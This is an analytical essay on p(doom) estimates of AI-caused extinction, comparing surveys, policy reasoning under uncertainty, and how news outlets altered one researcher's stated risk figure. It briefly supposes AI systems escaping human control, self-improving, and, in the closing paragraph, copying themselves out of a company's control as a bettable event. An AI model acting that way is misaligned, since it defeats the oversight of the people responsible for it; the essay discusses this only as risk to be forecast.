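People often compare these figures as if they measured the same thing. The gap between them would be less alarming if it came mostly from differences in the questions asked. The newest set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website where several AI models forecast disasters. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gives some of AIRO's results.

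| Who answered | What would happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | At least 10% |
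| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

The human figures are medians. The apparent rise among researchers between 2023 and 2024 may not be entirely real, because the median answer to one version of the 2023 question was already 10%.

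Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 doubles the expert panel's estimate of a catastrophe, whether progress is slow or rapid. The definition of disaster can matter more. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Other studies use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller losses. MIT Sloan reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

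Different definitions and deadlines can easily make two estimates differ by a factor of ten. But they can't explain why the worried and sceptical groups in the institute's follow-up differed by a factor of about 170, because both groups were answering the same question with the same deadline. A minister who asks for the definition behind every number will clear up some of the confusion, but most of the disagreement will remain.

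### What a government has to justify

The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a rule would burden particular companies and users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, it owes the people who would have benefited an explanation they can examine, and an expert estimate of 3% doesn't give them one.

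They also think politicians don't make good use of the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. As they see it, politicians turn the numbers back into the vague fears that experts had tried to quantify.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number can't justify a restriction. But they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and for that reason they discuss only biases that would make estimates too high. The principle about freedom also protects people who don't want others to expose them to a serious danger. If there is a real chance that releasing a model would kill people, those at risk have as much right to an explanation as the company that wants to release it.

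AI Impacts replies more generally that policy always relies on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. This is nearly right, though a government can refuse to act without believing that the risk is small, just as a court can acquit someone who is probably guilty. But courts demand strong proof because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A government that demands strong proof of danger from AI is also judging which mistake would be worse. It can avoid naming a probability, but it still has to decide whether the danger is large enough to act on.

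Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended extinction forecasts as one input to policy, alongside scenarios and predictions in words. She pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own predictions when they call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

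Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance, so would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

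The sceptic's numbers contradict each other, although Hickman doesn't mention it. A 1% chance of the attack, with a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if it happens, gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's overall figure of 1 in a million. A sceptic who had said only "very unlikely" and "I'd worry more" could not have found this contradiction, so it supports Hickman's case better than her original example does.

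She also cites Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same period, one news outlet reported that an invasion probably wouldn't happen and another that it wouldn't. The forecasts were impressive, given that many people thought the question unanswerable, but wars between neighbours have many precedents, and forecasters could follow the build-up of Russian troops. Forecasts of AI extinction can improve in this way only if forecasters have comparable evidence to follow.

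### Not knowing the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, they could be confident that restricting it makes things worse. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk is high.

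Alexander had made a related argument in 2023 against the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that nobody could foresee where AI would lead and that people should press ahead. Alexander replied that not knowing how large a risk is doesn't make it small. If an engineer doesn't know whether a bridge will hold, that isn't a reason to drive across it.

Ignorance doesn't make a risk large either. In titotal's example, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, gives a "modesty probability" of 5% that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is about 700 times too high.

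Alexander shows that "we don't know" doesn't imply "it will be fine", but no one can derive a probability of extinction from his argument. People can look up how often bridges fail and volcanoes erupt. For AI, they have only the arguments for and against the danger, and a government needs reasons for treating the risk as tiny, just as it would for treating it as large.

### Policies for a range of estimates

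Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Here is an invented example. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A rule that makes AI companies report accidents costs $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of everyday harm, and removes 1% of whatever extinction risk there is. A long pause in AI development costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk. These are the expected net benefits:

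| Risk of extinction with neither policy | Accident reporting | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.1 billion | −$995 billion |
| 0.38% | $4.8 billion | −$810 billion |
| 3% | $31 billion | $500 billion |
| 20% | $201 billion | $9,000 billion |

The reporting rule is worthwhile in every row, so people who disagree about extinction risk can all support it. A government that doesn't know which row is correct should adopt it. But if the risk is 20% and the government adopts only policies that everybody can support, it gives up nearly all the available benefit. The reader who asked about high risks was worried about this. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, and the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts were on opposite sides of that threshold.

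The other inputs matter just as much. A year of output is a very low value for everyone's lives. At ten times that value, the pause is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.2%, and even the superforecasters' median is high enough to justify it. If people count everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability would justify the pause, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a reason to believe in God.

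If a pause would increase the risk, however, it is a bad idea whatever the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions in general increase the risk. On that view, the argument should be about what a pause would do rather than how likely extinction is. Another of their readers noticed that p(doom) leaves out the effect of a pause. A low estimate may already assume that people will take precautions, in which case using it to argue against precautions would be circular.

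A forecast that compares the risk with and without a policy avoids this problem. In the study that MIT Sloan describes, experts answered each question both ways. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe without extra precautions, but only five with reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The 2026 panel's figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress don't measure the effect of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology is hard, which is very different from one country slowing it by law while others carry on.

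### Smaller disasters as evidence

A government can also decide in advance what would make it act. It could require accident reports now and prepare stricter rules that take effect if AI causes a disaster of a certain size. People who disagree about how likely extinction is could still agree on such a plan, but it works only if a smaller disaster comes first and leaves time to respond, which Soares doubted.

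The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) could help with such plans because it covers losses that people may live to see, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of 10% of the world's population. Every week, each model searches the web and gives a probability with its reasons. The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

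According to Harford, AI models estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Human experts thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 2% chance of happening by 2050, and only a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030. The similarity between these forecasts is weak evidence that either is right, because the models have access to published human estimates. The models' good record on short-range questions doesn't show that they can forecast catastrophes, for the same reasons that apply to people.

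Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. That depends on whether worried people and sceptics make different forecasts about the smaller ones. Suppose a government gives equal weight to a worried group that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptical group that puts it at 0.12%, for an average of about 10%. Suppose also that the worried group gave a smaller disaster a 90% chance of happening by some date, and the sceptics gave it 30%. If the disaster happens by then, the government should triple its odds that the worried group is right, which raises the average to 15%. If it doesn't, the average should fall to about 2.6%. But if both groups had given it 65%, the government would learn nothing about which of them to believe.

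So far, the forecasts look more like that last case. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would be a good reason to regulate whatever caused it, but it would do little to settle the argument about extinction unless the two sides had first found a disaster short of extinction on which their forecasts differ.

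## Stating a probability of AI extinction in public

Few people read forecasting studies. Most people who see a probability of AI extinction see it in a headline or a social media post, which has room for little more than the number.

The term p(doom) is written in the notation of probability theory. AI researchers and rationalists used it among themselves to ask quickly how worried somebody was. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) recalls that in 2023 the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) explained the term to general readers of the news site Axios.

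The shorthand causes few problems among people who can ask each other what they mean by it, but it leaves out most of what a newspaper reader would need to know.

### One set of beliefs, five numbers

Scribner notes that some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. People also have different time frames in mind, and some estimate the risk assuming that somebody builds superintelligent AI.

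Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build superintelligent AI by 2100. If they do, she thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of it by then, and if that happens, a 40% chance that it will kill everyone by then. She also thinks a quarter of the extinction risk falls within the next ten years. Here are five numbers she could give:

| What she is estimating | Probability |
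|---|---|
| People lose control, if somebody builds it | 50% |
| People lose control by 2100 | 30% |
| Everyone dies, if somebody builds it | 20% |
| Everyone dies by 2100 | 12% |
| Everyone dies within ten years | 3% |

She could honestly call any of these her p(doom). Two people who both say 10% may likewise disagree about nearly everything.

The condition matters a great deal for Yudkowsky, whom Shendruk lists at above 95%. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligent AI. A reader could fully accept that claim and still put the overall chance of extinction at 20%, because she expects governments to prevent anyone from building it. An overall figure above 95% would also mean having almost no hope that governments will prevent it.

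Journalists can copy a probability correctly but change what it refers to. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 post and now runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25%. Scribner describes this as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Shendruk lists the same range in a table of p(doom) figures and defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. If Amodei meant something broader, his estimate for extinction is lower than her table suggests.

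### "More than 10%" in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) quotes his warning that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, replied the same day. He said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

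He also called the risk from current models "low". He worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity, but did not explain how it would kill everyone, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

Hubinger's statement was fairly clear for a p(doom) estimate. He named an outcome and a deadline, and he marked the number as his own judgement with "I personally think".

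Hubinger's statement was less clear about his best guess, because "more than 10%" gives only a minimum. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two figures don't contradict each other, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors and may happen more than ten years from now. But a reader can't tell whether his ten-year estimate is closer to 11% or to 60%.

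The word "could" is also ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might literally mean the chance that AI becomes able to do it, which is higher than the chance that it does. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it does.

### How the number changed

The BBC kept the figure and the deadline intact, so careful reporting was possible. Other outlets changed one or the other within two days.

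Ten years from Hubinger's post is September 2036. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gave the deadline correctly in the article but as "within the decade" under the headline. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the deadline in its headline with the vague word "soon".

The year 2030 seems to have come from Coxon. Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, changed Coxon's "end of the decade" to "by 2030" in the headline. A day later, Chen (2026) combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* and credited the result to Coxon, although the article kept the two statements separate. Even Shendruk, who quotes Hubinger exactly, then describes his claim as a greater than 10% chance that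 AI will destroy us by 2030.

This is a large change. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is only about 4%:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger considers today's models fairly safe, so his own figure for 2030 may well be lower than that. The altered version, a 10% chance by the end of 2030, would imply about 22% over ten years if the risk stayed constant, which is more than double his minimum. In 2031 many people will also remember it as a failed prediction, even though the person they attribute it to never made it and it gave survival a 90% chance.

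Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years but dropped "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which changes what the number means. If there is a 50% chance of good safeguards, an overall risk of 10% could be the average of a 19% risk without them and a 1% risk with them. In this example, someone who reads 10% as the risk without safeguards would underestimate that risk by about half.

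Some reports made the claim vaguer instead. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* said some experts "privately fear a double-digit risk", which could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and Hubinger's post was public. Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which could be as low as one in a billion.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the 10% figure to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the American football playoffs. The comparison gives fans a good sense of how big 10% is. It may also make the number look better founded than it is, since people who calculate playoff odds can use data from decades of games.

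### Borrowed authority

Shendruk objects that the 10% sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something other people don't. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says people trust it because of the speaker's reputation, although no method supports it. Wright similarly complains that the convention disguises subjective hunches as objective statistics and confuses an already anxious public.

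Critics are right that nobody calculated the 10%. But some of its apparent authority came from the reporting. Hubinger had qualified the estimate with "I personally think". Wright, who was criticizing false authority, says that Hubinger "confidently declared" the likelihood to be greater than 10%, which makes the statement sound more authoritative than it was. Several headlines did keep "believes" or "says".

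Shendruk goes too far when she says that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, although neither group did well. She also remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and always been wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The accelerator safety analysis that relied on the Earth's survival has the same flaw.

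Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability from an expert implies expertise in the subject, and that nobody can have expertise in AI extinction. Nobody has observed AI wipe out a species, and no field has a track record of predicting it. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could study populations and earlier outbreaks, and they understood how viruses spread. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume that he has comparable knowledge.

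Gold adds that Hubinger left university in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years' professional experience. This point is weaker because, if the expertise can't exist, a longer career wouldn't supply it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, gives 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

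Gold accepts that people can use such numbers to compare and update their beliefs, but he objects to publishing them. He would like AI researchers to describe how things could go wrong without giving a probability. Gold himself says that AI poses serious risks, and Hubinger would agree, yet Gold thinks Hubinger's statement was wildly irresponsible. If both men had said only that AI poses "serious risks", a listener could not have told that they disagreed.

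### Scenarios instead of figures

Harford is more interested in what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, some are bids for attention, and others build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built his by heavily advertising his successes, though his methods didn't work especially well. Harford also tells of a court astrologer whose correct prediction of a lady's death so alarmed Louis XI of France that the king decided to execute him. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer tried to save himself by saying it would come three days before the king's, and for that purpose the forecast's accuracy hardly mattered.

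Forecasts can also help people make decisions, but Harford thinks an accurate number is often not enough. His example comes from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning. Planners at a mainframe computer company had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford says the company should have hired a science-fiction writer, since even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left it making the wrong machines.

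He doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a catastrophe. Hubinger's post supports him, because a reader who fully accepted the 10% would still not know whether to worry about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or something else, and each requires different precautions.

Scenarios can also mislead through the conjunction fallacy, because each added detail makes a story less likely but can make it more convincing. And a government with ten frightening scenarios and money to prepare for two has to judge which are more likely. It can do that without percentages, but it needs more to go on than the scenarios themselves.

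Readers can also take the wrong number from a scenario. *AI 2027* is the kind of detailed story Harford recommends, but many people remember the date in its title better than the events it describes.

### Pinker and Alexander

That date came up in a public quarrel between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a debate, with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought debates rewarded showmanship, and he asked whether it wouldn't be better to bet on predictions that people can check than on who wins over an audience. He repeated his view that most scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity are "preposterous".

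Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, partly by going through Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, language models failed at questions like how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add one. Alexander expected larger models to stop failing at them, Pinker disagreed, and the next model could answer them. In 2023 Pinker said of AI's abilities, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander answered with a graph of how much they had improved since.

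Alexander clearly won the argument about trophies. Pinker's "I doubt" is harder to score because he didn't say how strong his doubt was or how to measure improvement. If he had given improvement a 30% chance, his score on that question would be mediocre, and if he had given it a 1% chance, his score would be terrible. Alexander's success doesn't show that his estimate of extinction is right, because predicting what AI will be able to do is a different task from predicting whether people will lose control of it.

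Pinker took up that estimate on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He reports that Alexander has put the probability of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. The two fractions come from separate posts by Alexander, so they may be separate estimates made at different times rather than a single range.

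Pinker says that Alexander has given no dates for this. He then supplies one, pointing out that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was only six weeks away. He adds that the median dates were later. But 2027 is when AI becomes superintelligent in the story. It kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, as Pinker's own opening quotation shows. A hasty reader could easily conclude that Alexander sees a one in three chance of extinction in 2027.

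Pinker's complaint about the missing date is fair. A one in five chance by 2035 is a very different claim from a one in five chance by 2200, and a critic has trouble arguing with a number that could mean either. The comparison with Rubio is less fair, because it makes the estimate sound absurd by placing it next to an ordinary political event, when the chance of one event has no bearing on the chance of the other.

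Pinker's own word, "preposterous", is also vague. It might mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and he applied it only to *most* of the scenarios. Even if each scenario is very unlikely, there may be enough of them that their combined probability isn't small, so someone could agree with Pinker about every scenario he has read and still be worried.

### When someone sincerely believes 10%

Sceptics have accused AI companies of using talk of extinction as marketing. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that people there really are scared. That answers the accusation of insincerity, but someone can be sincerely frightened without having a good basis for the probability they state.

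If Hubinger does believe 10%, however, saying only that AI carries "some risk" would also mislead people. A surgeon might privately think a patient has a 10% chance of dying during an operation but tell him only that every operation carries some risk. If he agreed to it assuming she meant one in a thousand, he would have good reason to be angry when he learned what she really thought, even if her 10% was only a hunch. She should have told him the number and said it was a hunch, just as Valentine's financial adviser, who made a guess sound like a calculation, should have told the client where the number came from.

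The public also learns from the number how worried Hubinger is, even if the number is inaccurate. He helps run a company that is building the technology he fears. According to Chen, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express such fears privately but speak carefully in public. Voters may reasonably want to know that the person in charge of this research thinks his industry has more than a one in ten chance of killing them, and they would not have learned that if he had said only that there was "some risk".

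This argument supports speaking out only for people who already have an estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't seem to have settled on one. In October 2026, after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he published a long post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. He describes the debate in layers: the first objections that occur to people, the usual replies, and the replies to those. Until recently, he says, his own reasons for not worrying came from the first layer. He hopes readers who dismiss the risk for similar reasons will at least learn that answers exist.

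Gowers does use numbers, but as suppositions. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. He also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. (That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000.) Neither example requires him to say how large the risk is, and a newspaper would find it hard to report either number as his estimate.

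His approach, unlike Hubinger's post, lets readers find the step at which they disagree. It also takes thousands of words and doesn't tell readers precisely how frightened he is. That imprecision is honest for someone who hasn't made up his mind, but Hubinger would have been hiding something if he had written the same post while privately believing the probability was 10%.

### Wordings that are harder to misread

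Hubinger could have written, "My gut feeling is that AI has at least a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone by 2036." This is about as short as his own sentence. A calendar year is harder to confuse with "the end of the decade", and "of killing" removes the ambiguity in "could". "Gut feeling" is clearer than "I personally think", which an expert might also say about a calculation. If his best guess was well above 10%, he should have given that instead of a minimum.

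There is some reason to hope that reporters would keep a blunt label. Scribner quoted Hinton's remark about wild guesses directly after his estimate of 10% to 20%. Harford reported in a single sentence that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. But both journalists were writing about the weakness of such numbers, so a reporter in a hurry might have left the warning out.

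Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe may have deserved more attention than the 10% figure. Outsiders can ask the company whether the statement is true and what a plan would contain, then check again in a year, but nobody can check the 10% figure that way.

Coxon described what "the people building AI" believe without saying how many of them believe it or how strongly. He could have said roughly how many colleagues he had discussed the risk with and what odds they gave, without naming anyone. Even "most of the dozen people I asked said more than 5%" would have given readers much more information and shown that he was reporting conversations.

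Alexander could state the outcome and year whenever he gives his figure, so that critics could not assume he means 2027. Pinker could replace "preposterous" with the highest probability he would accept, such as one in a thousand by 2100. If he thinks any number would be meaningless, he could say what evidence would make him take the danger seriously.

They could also make the bet Pinker asked for. It would have to be about something short of extinction, so that both would probably be alive to settle it, and they would have to disagree widely about how likely it is. One example is an AI system copying itself out of a company's control and staying out of it for a month by the end of 2028. They would also have to agree on who decides whether it happened.
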